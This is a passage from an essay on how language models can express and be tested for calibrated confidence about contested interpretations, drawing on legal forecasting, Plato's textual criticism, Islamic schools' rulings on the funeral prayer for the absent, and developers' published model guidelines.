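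General-purpose models have the same weakness. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term and found that much of the models' accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Anyone using rulings to test interpretation should therefore ask models how the court will read a particular phrase, and drop the item if the court never interprets that phrase, as happened with "landscaping" in *Snell*.

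A correct forecast of how a court will read a phrase doesn't show that the court read it correctly. In 1940 the Supreme Court let schools expel Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag. In 1943 it overruled that decision and held that the Constitution forbids forcing anyone to salute. A good forecaster could have predicted both rulings, although the relevant words of the Constitution hadn't changed. Holmes could reply that the law changed in 1943, but on that view a judge who asks what the law requires is only asking for a forecast of her own decision, which doesn't help her make it.

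Models agree with courts much less when asked who should win than when asked who will. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that GPT-4o agreed with the real outcome 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53% and Gemini 1.5 46%. Their one-point margin of error treats the 10,000 calls to each model as independent, but those calls repeated 500 questions. The margin is therefore closer to four points, and none of the three results is clearly different from a coin toss. They also note that in a common-law system, a decision for one party shifts the law in favour of similar parties. A model trained after a ruling might therefore agree with it only because the ruling changed the law.

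### Later discoveries

Nobody has Plato's own manuscripts, so editors work from medieval copies of copies. Where these disagree, at most one reading can be right, as Antigone's *The Science of Blunders* (2026) explains. Where every copy seems wrong, an editor has to make a conjecture, or guess, about what Plato wrote. Occasionally someone later unearths a papyrus many centuries older than the medieval copies, and editors can check whether it contains the guessed words.

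Curtolo (2021), in *Notes on the papyri of Plato and the constitution of the text*, collected about 1,070 readings from Plato's 130 papyri and concluded that they contradict conjectures much more often than they confirm them. The article gives no totals for either outcome, and its lists look more evenly split. In 22 passages a papyrus supports the medieval text against a conjecture, and in 23 a papyrus has a reading that a scholar had already conjectured. But many of the 22 passages had several rival conjectures, making roughly 40 across the 22. If each conjecture is counted separately, a little under 40% of those in the lists were confirmed by a papyrus.

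Some failed conjectures concern a passage in Plato's *Symposium* where Alcibiades recalls that Socrates once stood thinking all day, until some Ionians in the camp carried their bedding outside to watch him. Editors doubted the word "Ionians" and proposed "onlookers", "young men", "Paeonians" and "foreigners". A papyrus from Oxyrhynchus in Egypt has "Ionians", as the medieval copies do. John Burnet had printed "onlookers" in his first Oxford edition, but he dropped it and about ten other conjectures from the second. The same papyrus confirmed a guess by Henri Estienne, a sixteenth-century printer, that a verb in the dialogue had one letter too many.

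In 12 of the 22 passages, at least one scholar had wanted to delete words that the papyrus turned out to contain. That suggests critics were too ready to delete, though confirming this would require a count of the proposed deletions that the papyrus supported.

Most records of conjectures can't be used to measure calibration because they include only the successes. For example, Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Database of Greek and Latin Conjectural Emendations Attested in MSS* (2025) describes a collection of conjectures that were later found in a manuscript. *Unpublished Conjectures at Leiden* quotes the scholar M.L. West's advice to record confirmed conjectures "for the honour of their authors". Editors have no such reason to record failed guesses. The Leiden article also warns that we can't always tell which manuscripts a scholar had access to, so some apparent conjectures may be readings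 the scholar had already seen.

Success rates depend on the state of the text too. In *On ‘Confirmed Conjectures’*, Hine discusses Seneca's *Natural Questions*, which he edited. The first printed edition followed a late, poor manuscript, and scholars mostly didn't find the better ones, or recognise their importance, until the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Until then, critics as good as Erasmus and Bentley had plenty of simple errors to correct. A high success rate on such a text may reflect the poor quality of the first edition more than the critics' skill.

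To test a model fairly, researchers would wait for a papyrus published after the model's training ended, ask the model about every doubtful passage the papyrus covers, and score the probability the model gives to each reading. The papyrus would still be an imperfect answer key, because some early papyri of Plato rephrase the text freely and a papyrus can share an error with the medieval copies.

A change of wording can change the meaning a lot. NHPR's *Ancient Greek Scroll's Hidden Contents Revealed Through Infrared Imaging* (2019) reports that new images of a papyrus about Plato's life revealed more than 150 new words. Scholars had read "charmed" where the papyrus has "enslaved", and the new text suggests that Plato was enslaved earlier than historians had thought. But skill at working out the wording is only indirect evidence of skill at working out the meaning. Hanafis and Shafi'is already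 agree on every letter of the verse about the three *quru'*, so an older copy would not settle their disagreement over what it means.

### Contradictions in a model's own answers

Researchers can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other even when no outside answer will ever be available. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) built a benchmark from such checks for models that predict events. Four of its checks are below, with examples from interpretation. $F(P)$ is the model's probability for claim $P$.

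| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(P)+F(\neg P)=1$ | The ban covers skates; it doesn't |
| Paraphrase | $F(P)=F(Q)$ if they mean the same | The ban covers skates; skates fall under the ban |
| Consequence | $F(P)\le F(Q)$ if $P$ implies $Q$ | Every Shafi'i jurist accepts the prayer; al-Nawawi accepts it |
| And/or | $F(P)+F(Q)=F(P\vee Q)+F(P\wedge Q)$ | *Quru'* means menstrual periods; it means times of purity |

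Suppose a model puts 70% on "periods" and, when asked separately, 55% on "times of purity". If exactly one reading is right, those numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.25. Taking 0.125 off each gives 57.5% and 42.5%. We can compare the two pairs by their squared errors, added over both readings:

$$\text{periods right: } 0.30^2+0.55^2=0.393\quad\text{against}\quad 0.425^2+0.425^2=0.361$$

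$$\text{purity right: } 0.70^2+0.45^2=0.693\quad\text{against}\quad 0.575^2+0.575^2=0.661$$

The corrected pair scores 0.031 better in both cases. So we can show, without knowing what the verse means, that the model's original numbers were worse than they needed to be.

The probabilities of the two readings only have to add up to 1 if exactly one reading must be right. A model that follows al-Ghazali might allow for both being right, which the and/or check tests. If it gives 70% and 55% to the two readings, 100% to at least one being right and 25% to both being right, the numbers are consistent, since $0.70+0.55=1.00+0.25$. If it gives 0% to both being right, they are inconsistent. A model that follows Field would fail the negation check by design, so testers should also ask for the probability that the question has no answer, and check that this and the probabilities of the claim and its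 negation add up to 1.

A model's overall figure should also equal the weighted average of the figures it gives for each school, using the weights it gives. For the user who was 80% likely to be Shafi'i and 20% likely to be Hanafi, that average was 77%. If the model gives 90% when asked directly whether the user's own school prescribes the funeral prayer for the absent, at least one of its numbers has to change, though this check doesn't show which.

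Models often fail the paraphrase check, both in the surveys of insurance language and in the trivia tests. Testers still need an expert to confirm that two wordings mean the same thing, since replacing "prescribed" with "permitted", for example, changes the meaning.

Passing all four checks in the table is weak evidence of knowledge. A model that answered 50% to everything would pass them. A model that had swapped the Shafi'i and Maliki positions and was 95% sure of both mistakes could also pass.

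### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

The psychologist Drazen Prelec published a method called the Bayesian truth serum in *Science* in 2004. It does need respondents, but nobody has to mark their answers. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. A person who gives answer $k$ scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

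where $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is the person's own prediction for answer $j$. The first term is positive if an answer is more common than people predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose 100 Hanbali jurists say whether they accept the prayer for an absent person who has already had a funeral.

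| Answer | Jurists | Their prediction | Answer score | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 80% yes, 20% no | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| No | 40 | 60% yes, 40% no | +0.42 | 0 |

Forty percent of the jurists answered "no", more than the 26% geometric mean of the predictions for that answer, so "no" scores well despite losing the vote.

The method rewards honesty because people have reason to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. Someone with a minority view will usually expect it to be more common than other people predict, so she expects her honest answer to score best. Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, then learn something about everyone else's opinions from their own. It also assumes that the others answer honestly and make sensible predictions.

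Those assumptions are doubtful when respondents belong to separate schools. Suppose a country has 70 Hanafi and 30 Shafi'i jurists, all asked whether Islamic law prescribes the funeral prayer for the absent. They answer by school, so 30% say yes. The Hanafis rarely meet a Shafi'i and predict 5%, while the Shafi'is know they are outnumbered and correctly predict 30%. "Yes" then scores +1.25 and "no" scores −0.21. The Shafi'i ruling scores higher because the Hanafis don't know how many Shafi'is there are. If the proportions were reversed, the Hanafi ruling could score higher for the same reason.

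This matters most if someone uses the method to find the truth, as Prelec and two colleagues proposed in 2017. Many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect others to get it wrong, so the right answer is more popular than predicted. But members of a minority school of interpretation learn what the majority thinks whether or not the minority is right, so their answer can be more popular than predicted even when it is wrong.

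If everyone knew the exact split, both answers would score zero and a jurist would lose nothing by lying. Surveying each school separately avoids these problems, although the members' opinions may still not be independent. The method may suit questions of taste better, at least among people who follow no school, and MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists artistic judgments among the method's current applications. Using several language models as respondents looks less promising. The three models in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* agreed with each other more than with the courts, possibly because they had learned from similar texts.

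### Can members of a school spot the outsider?

In a recognition test, researchers put the same questions to Shafi'i jurists and to a model told to answer as a Shafi'i. Other Shafi'is then read the unsigned answers and judge which came from members of their school. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar test for people in 2011, in which liberals and conservatives try to pass as each other. The school of Hillel would presumably have done well on such a test, because it taught Shammai's opinions as well as its own.

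A related experiment used one philosopher in place of a school. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, then asked the model and Dennett the same ten questions. For each question, experts on his work tried to pick out his answer from a set of five, the other four of which were by the model. They were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-3 is very old now, and a current model's answers would probably be harder to tell from Dennett's.

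The judges may be reacting to style. A model that opens with the right blessing and cites al-Nawawi could pass with a wrong ruling, particularly if the judges don't look anything up. Researchers could reduce this by cutting every answer to a ruling and its reasons. They should also include answers from Malikis trying to pass as Shafi'is, to see how well an informed outsider does.

Researchers would turn this into a test of calibration by asking the model for the probability that the judges will accept each answer as a member's, then computing a Brier score. The score would measure how well the model predicts what the judges expect of a member, which may be narrower than what the school allows. For example, Hanbali judges might reject an answer from a fellow Hanbali who sided with Ibn Taymiyya on the funeral prayer.

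## How should a model word its confidence about an interpretation?

Suppose a Muslim woman whose aunt has died abroad asks a model whether she can offer the funeral prayer from home. The model could answer according to her school of Islamic law, compare the schools, say which ruling it finds most convincing, or tell her to ask an imam. Each policy has a good case, and they work best in combination. If she has named her school, the model should answer by that school's standards. If she hasn't, it should compare the schools briefly. It should give its own opinion only to people who ask for it, and refer her to an imam when the answer depends on something only he can judge.

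### Answering from inside a tradition

The *AI Christian Benchmark*, from the evangelical Protestant network The Gospel Coalition, argues for the first policy. It recommends answering questions about a religion from "the consensus of its adherents", then asking whether the user wanted another religion's perspective. A Catholic who asks what the Eucharist is probably wants to know what her church teaches, and other people's objections would only delay the answer. The model can report the teaching without accepting it, just as Raz's Catholic could with rabbinical law.

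For the *AI Christian Benchmark*, seven Christian scholars graded seven AI platforms on seven common searches, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Does God exist?" An answer that broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of faith that most churches share, scored at least 65 out of 100. One that also reflected The Gospel Coalition's founding documents and historic Protestant creeds scored at least 80. Graham's summary lists average scores of 64 for DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity, 61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 59 for GPT-4o, 52 for Grok 4, 50 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 40 for Meta's Llama. The Gospel Coalition describes the top two as broadly consistent with the creed, although both averaged below 65.

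The Gospel Coalition objects to "all sides" answers, which give roughly equal space to Christian, Muslim, Jewish and secular views. Its complaint is fair when the user asks what Christians believe. But most of its seven questions don't name a religion, and a Muslim or an atheist might also ask who Jesus is. A model can't follow the advice to answer from inside the tradition until it knows which tradition that is.

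"The consensus of its adherents" is also ambiguous. It could mean what a church officially teaches or what its members would say in a poll, and these can differ a lot, as they do for Catholics on contraception. The grading has a similar problem, since a Catholic answer to "What is the gospel?" could be entirely faithful to Catholic teaching and still miss the 80 mark, which follows Protestant creeds.

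One of the benchmark's examples of a good answer mixes two standards. Asked whether Jesus rose from the dead, DeepSeek replied that believers consider it a fact and that many scholars consider it highly probable. The first claim reports Christian teaching, which anyone can check in a creed. The second estimates how many scholars agree, so checking it would take a survey of a specified group of scholars. A reader could easily think both claims are equally well established.

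### Comparing traditions

The best argument for comparison is the danger that Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse, in which a model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. This bypasses the discussion through which people normally work out what the term means. Their examples include "Fatwa Engines" and "Digital Rabbis" that reduce a varied religious tradition to a single meaning.

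Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to worry more when a model settles an ambiguous question than when a person does. A model answers a huge number of people, so any pattern in its answers spreads widely. Users tend to treat its polished reply as final, whereas they might argue with a friend's opinion. And courts and fatwa councils have known procedures and rival authorities that can challenge them, while a chatbot usually has neither.

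They accept that a model must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and they object only when the choice does harm. On that basis, a model can usually tell a Shafi'i what Shafi'i law recommends, because the user chose the school and the model named it. The model does harm if it gives the same ruling to someone who asked about "Islam" and doesn't mention that other schools disagree. A model that answers from within a school can also hide disagreement inside that school, for example by leaving out Ibn Taymiyya's view when a Hanbali asks about the funeral prayer.

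Comparing views has drawbacks too. A grieving user may not want a survey of four schools. In FMG-Bench, weaker models scored lower when told to compare. And if a model gives equal space to a view that every Shafi'i manual contains and a view that one modern writer holds, the reader will wrongly think the school is split.

### Giving the model's own reading, or none

A model that compares views still chooses which ones to include and which to put first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn of "normative smuggling", where a model replaces the user's reasons with its own criteria and presents the result as neutral. One remedy is for the model to state its opinion, with a probability and its reasons. A user can more easily discount an opinion she knows about than one that only affects the order of the paragraphs.

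This policy works best where something will eventually settle the question, such as a court ruling on the park ordinance. Nobody can score the model's probability that God's law prescribes the funeral prayer, so the policy works badly there. The problem is worse when many people ask the same model. Suppose a model gives the Hanafi ruling a 55% probability and the alternative 45%, and always answers with the more probable one. Everyone who asks will get the Hanafi ruling, even though the model rated the two almost equally probable.

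Abstaining avoids that problem, and a human authority can often do things that a chatbot can't. An imam or a rabbi can ask about the person's circumstances, and a ruling from someone whose authority she recognises may itself settle what she should do. But a model that abstains withholds good answers along with bad ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulated a model that got 25% of factual questions wrong and had a typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

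A referral can also favor one interpretation. If the chatbot sends the woman to the nearest mosque and the imam there is Hanafi, it has in effect chosen the Hanafi ruling for her. It would do better to tell her what the schools hold and suggest that she ask an imam of her own school.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that on topics with several perspectives, the company's models should describe the significant views fairly and give the strongest arguments for each. They should also never avoid a topic merely because it is controversial, since OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a kind of agenda.

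OpenAI wants models to give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". For the funeral prayer, a model would still have to decide how to weight the schools, which also disagree about which side has the better evidence.

The *Model Spec* separately advises models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to do so more explicitly when a mistake could have serious consequences. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking suits factual questions, but on the funeral prayer, a confident "yes" would rank best for a Shafi'i and worst for a Maliki.

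OpenAI also tells models to use everyday phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. That seems reasonable for interpretive questions, because a percentage can make a vague claim look precise. Naming the school and writing "almost certainly" is more useful than giving a bare 70%. If the user asks for a number, the model should attach it to a specific claim, such as "I'm 97% sure that the Shafi'i school recommends this."

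These quotations come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so the current wording may differ.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. A user who mentions that she is Catholic hasn't told the model to assert Catholic doctrine as fact. Her religion only affects which facts are most relevant to her, so the model can put Catholic teaching first as long as it presents it as Catholic teaching. OpenAI also says that the *Model Spec* is partly a target and that its current models don't fully meet it.

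Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's new constitution*, the company's January 2026 announcement of its constitution, explains that Anthropic prefers giving its model reasons to giving it fixed rules, which can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. The constitution counts honesty as part of ethics and generally ranks ethics above helpfulness. Anthropic also wants Claude to show nuance when people disagree about morality. A model that followed those priorities wouldn't hide a disagreement between schools of interpretation just to give the user a neater answer.

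*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* found almost no mention of religion in either company's document and recommended explicit policies. General rules can cover religious questions without naming them, but they leave important choices open, such as whether a model should ask which school a user follows before giving a ruling. A developer could make that decision and publish it so that the schools could object.

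### Why "perhaps" isn't enough

Models can sound cautious while steering the user towards a single interpretation. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash 24 ambiguous social situations. In one, a woman laughs at everything her date says, then says goodbye without mentioning another meeting. Gemini replied that there was "a strong possibility" she wanted to see him again. In 63 of the 72 responses, the model used hedging words but organised the answer around one favoured reading.

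Many of the models also gave advice that made sense only if that reading was right. Hedging does little good in such cases. If a chatbot tells the grieving woman that the prayer is "perhaps" valid and then explains how to perform it, she would reasonably conclude that she should go ahead.

The study is small, and only one researcher coded the responses. The team didn't report whether a second person would have coded them the same way. The totals also conflict. Yuan and colleagues report that nine responses kept the ambiguity open and showed none of the patterns they were looking for. But Gemini gave advice that assumed a reading in all 24 of its responses, GPT-4o did so in 23, and Claude hedged around one reading in 22. At least 69 of the 72 responses therefore showed one of the patterns, so at most three could have shown none.

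A model can be right to favour one reading. If the evidence makes it 80% likely that the woman wants another date, "she probably does" is a good answer. The researchers chose situations where nobody could verify the right interpretation, but some interpretations may still have been more likely than others. A better test would compare how strongly the model favours a reading with how strongly the evidence supports it, and check whether the model mentions the other serious possibilities.

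Where a hedge goes in the sentence also matters. "Islamic law probably allows this" has the same fault as a bare 70%, because it doesn't show what the model is unsure about. "I think the Shafi'i school allows this, but I'm not sure I remember correctly" shows that the doubt is about the model's memory. "The Shafi'i school allows this and the Maliki school doesn't" has no hedge, but it gives the user a much better idea of how contested the question is.

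### Matching words to internal confidence

Faithful calibration is the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence. Unlike ordinary calibration, it doesn't require an answer key. By Yona and colleagues' definition, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one.

Researchers can estimate internal confidence by counting contradictions among repeated answers. For a sentence $s$ and $K$ further responses $R_1,\dots,R_K$ to the same question,

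$$\mathrm{conf}(s)=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[R_k\text{ contradicts }s]$$

If 4 of 20 repeated answers contradict the sentence, the confidence is 0.8, and the wording should sound about 80% sure.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use each hedging phrase at a stable level of internal confidence across 11 sets of questions. The models didn't have to use "perhaps" for the same level of confidence as people do.

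Models mostly didn't use a given phrase at the same level of confidence across different sets of questions. Liu and Cohan calculated GPT-5's average confidence for each phrase on one set of questions, then used those averages to predict its confidence on other questions. The predictions missed by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and by 26 on other sets. For most models, the order of phrases by confidence was similar from one set to the next, but for several this was largely due to the difference between hedged and unhedged answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when the researchers left out sentences with no hedge. A user of that model could learn that an unhedged answer usually reflected more confidence than a hedged one, but not much about the difference between "likely" and "possibly".

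Even with perfect faithful calibration, a model can give a one-sided answer. A model trained mostly on Hanafi books might answer no all 20 times it is asked whether Islamic law prescribes a funeral prayer for the absent. Its internal confidence would then be 1, so "I'm certain it doesn't" would match exactly, but the user would never learn that two of the four Sunni schools disagree. Yona and colleagues explicitly exclude ambiguous and contested questions from their proposal, so this isn't a criticism of how they use faithful calibration.

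The opposite failure is possible too. A model that knows all four schools well might alternate between the Hanafi and Shafi'i rulings. It could then faithfully say "I'm not sure", but the user would think it didn't know the subject.

Faithful calibration is therefore more useful for claims about a named school than for claims about "Islamic law". Testers could also ask a model about each school separately, then see what it leaves out when the question doesn't name one. If it consistently gives the Maliki position with confidence when asked directly but leaves it out of a general answer, a lack of knowledge can't explain the omission.

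### Three sample answers

A good answer makes clear which standard it uses, how confident the model is under that standard, how far people disagree, and what would change the answer. It can do all this in ordinary prose. The woman whose aunt died abroad hasn't said which school she follows, so a model might reply:

> I'm sorry about your aunt. Whether you can offer the funeral prayer from home depends on your school. The Shafi'i school recommends it. The Hanbali school permits it, though Ibn Taymiyya accepted it only if nobody had prayed over the person where they died, so it may matter whether your aunt has had a funeral. The Hanafi and Maliki schools don't accept it, because they hold that the Prophet's prayer for the Negus was unique to him. The Ja'fari school also requires the body to be present. I'm almost certain these are the schools' standard positions. Which school do you follow,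 or is there an imam you usually ask? Whichever school you follow, you can make a personal supplication for her now.

She can make the supplication, which none of the schools objects to. The confidence in this answer applies to what the schools hold, and the model makes no claim about which is right.

In the park case, suppose a lawyer asks whether the ban on vehicles applies to an ambulance on an emergency call, and wants percentages:

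> I'm about 98% sure that most English speakers would call an ambulance a vehicle, so the words on the sign cover it. I'm also about 95% sure that a court wouldn't penalise the driver for entering to save a life. Lawyers disagree more about the reason than the result. Some would say that a separate exemption for emergency vehicles overrides the ban, and others that the ban was never meant to keep ambulances out. I haven't seen the town's ordinance. If it exempts emergency vehicles, my second figure would rise to almost 100%, but if it bans ambulances by name, that figure would be much lower.

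A single figure for "the ban applies" would have combined confidence about what the words mean with confidence about the likely ruling. The distinction matters even more for roller skates, where a follower of Hart would say that the rule does not settle whether they are banned.

A student might ask what the green light means in *The Great Gatsby*:

> To Gatsby, the light on Daisy's dock stands for his hope of winning her back. The text makes that fairly clear, and I expect nearly all readers to agree. Its meaning in the novel as a whole is more open. Most teachers would probably accept love, money or the American Dream, and you don't have to choose just one. One critic connects it with the traffic signals of 1920s New York, a much less common reading. A letter from Fitzgerald about the light could change the answer if you think a novel means what its author intended, but not if you judge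 by the text alone.

This avoids saying that every interpretation is equally good. The closing question leaves some of the interpreting to the student, which partly addresses the worry that chatbots explain symbols to people who could have thought about them on their own.

### When the school is unknown

A model doesn't always have to ask which school of interpretation the user follows. OpenAI says that if someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption, but if someone asks for the Giants' roster, it should find out which team they mean unless it already knows that they are a San Francisco fan.

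The choice depends on how sure the model is and how bad a wrong guess would be. Let $p$ be the probability that its guess about the school is right, $L$ the cost of giving a ruling from the wrong school, and $c$ the cost of bothering the user with a question. Guessing is better if

$$(1-p)L<c$$

If a wrong ruling is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the model should guess only when it is more than 95% sure. Someone who writes in Indonesian is probably Shafi'i, but the model should still say it is assuming so, because a visitor or a convert may follow another school. When a question has only two main answers, such as one about the funeral prayer, giving both and then asking is often easiest.

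### When the school regards the matter as settled

Suppose the woman replies that she is Shafi'i. The model should now say "Yes, your school recommends it", without "perhaps" or "some scholars believe". Al-Nawawi reported that nobody in the school disputes the prayer, so a hedge would misrepresent the school. Similarly, a Catholic who asks whether her church teaches the Assumption of Mary should hear that it is a dogma, not that Catholics hold a range of views.

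How much the model should say about other schools depends on what she plans to do. If she is going to pray at home, the Maliki ruling makes no difference to her. If she wants to organise a prayer at a mosque with a Maliki imam, she needs to know that he may refuse.

Evidence from outside a school can disprove a claim that is settled within it. If someone asks about the classical Shafi'i four-year limit on pregnancy because of a real paternity dispute, the model can say with high confidence that the school set this limit, but it should add that no pregnancy lasts that long and that a DNA test can identify the father.

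### When the asker wants to know which school is right

This is the hardest case, and the usual ways of avoiding it aren't neutral. When a model is asked for an opinion, OpenAI wants it to present its answer as "inherently subjective" instead of expressing uncertainty. That suits a question about the best ice cream. But the *mukhatti'a* hold that God has one ruling on the funeral prayer, so to them the question isn't subjective. A model that calls it a matter of opinion rejects their view without giving a reason. Saying "there's no right answer" has the same fault, for the reason Dworkin gave.

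Saying "I don't know which school is right, and I can't check" commits the model to much less. The model should then explain that the dispute is about who has to prove that the Prophet's prayer for the Negus was an exception. Someone who thinks the Prophet's acts apply to everyone unless there is evidence otherwise has a reason to favour the Shafi'i ruling, while someone convinced that this prayer was his privilege will favour the Hanafi and Maliki one.

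If she still wants the model's own view, it can say which argument it finds stronger, and why. It should make clear that this is a judgement about the arguments and does not affect the Shafi'i school's ruling. It should be wary of giving a percentage that nobody could check against an outcome. If she insists on a percentage, the model should first check that it gives similar figures when the question is worded in several equivalent ways. If it doesn't, it should tell her that it has no stable view.
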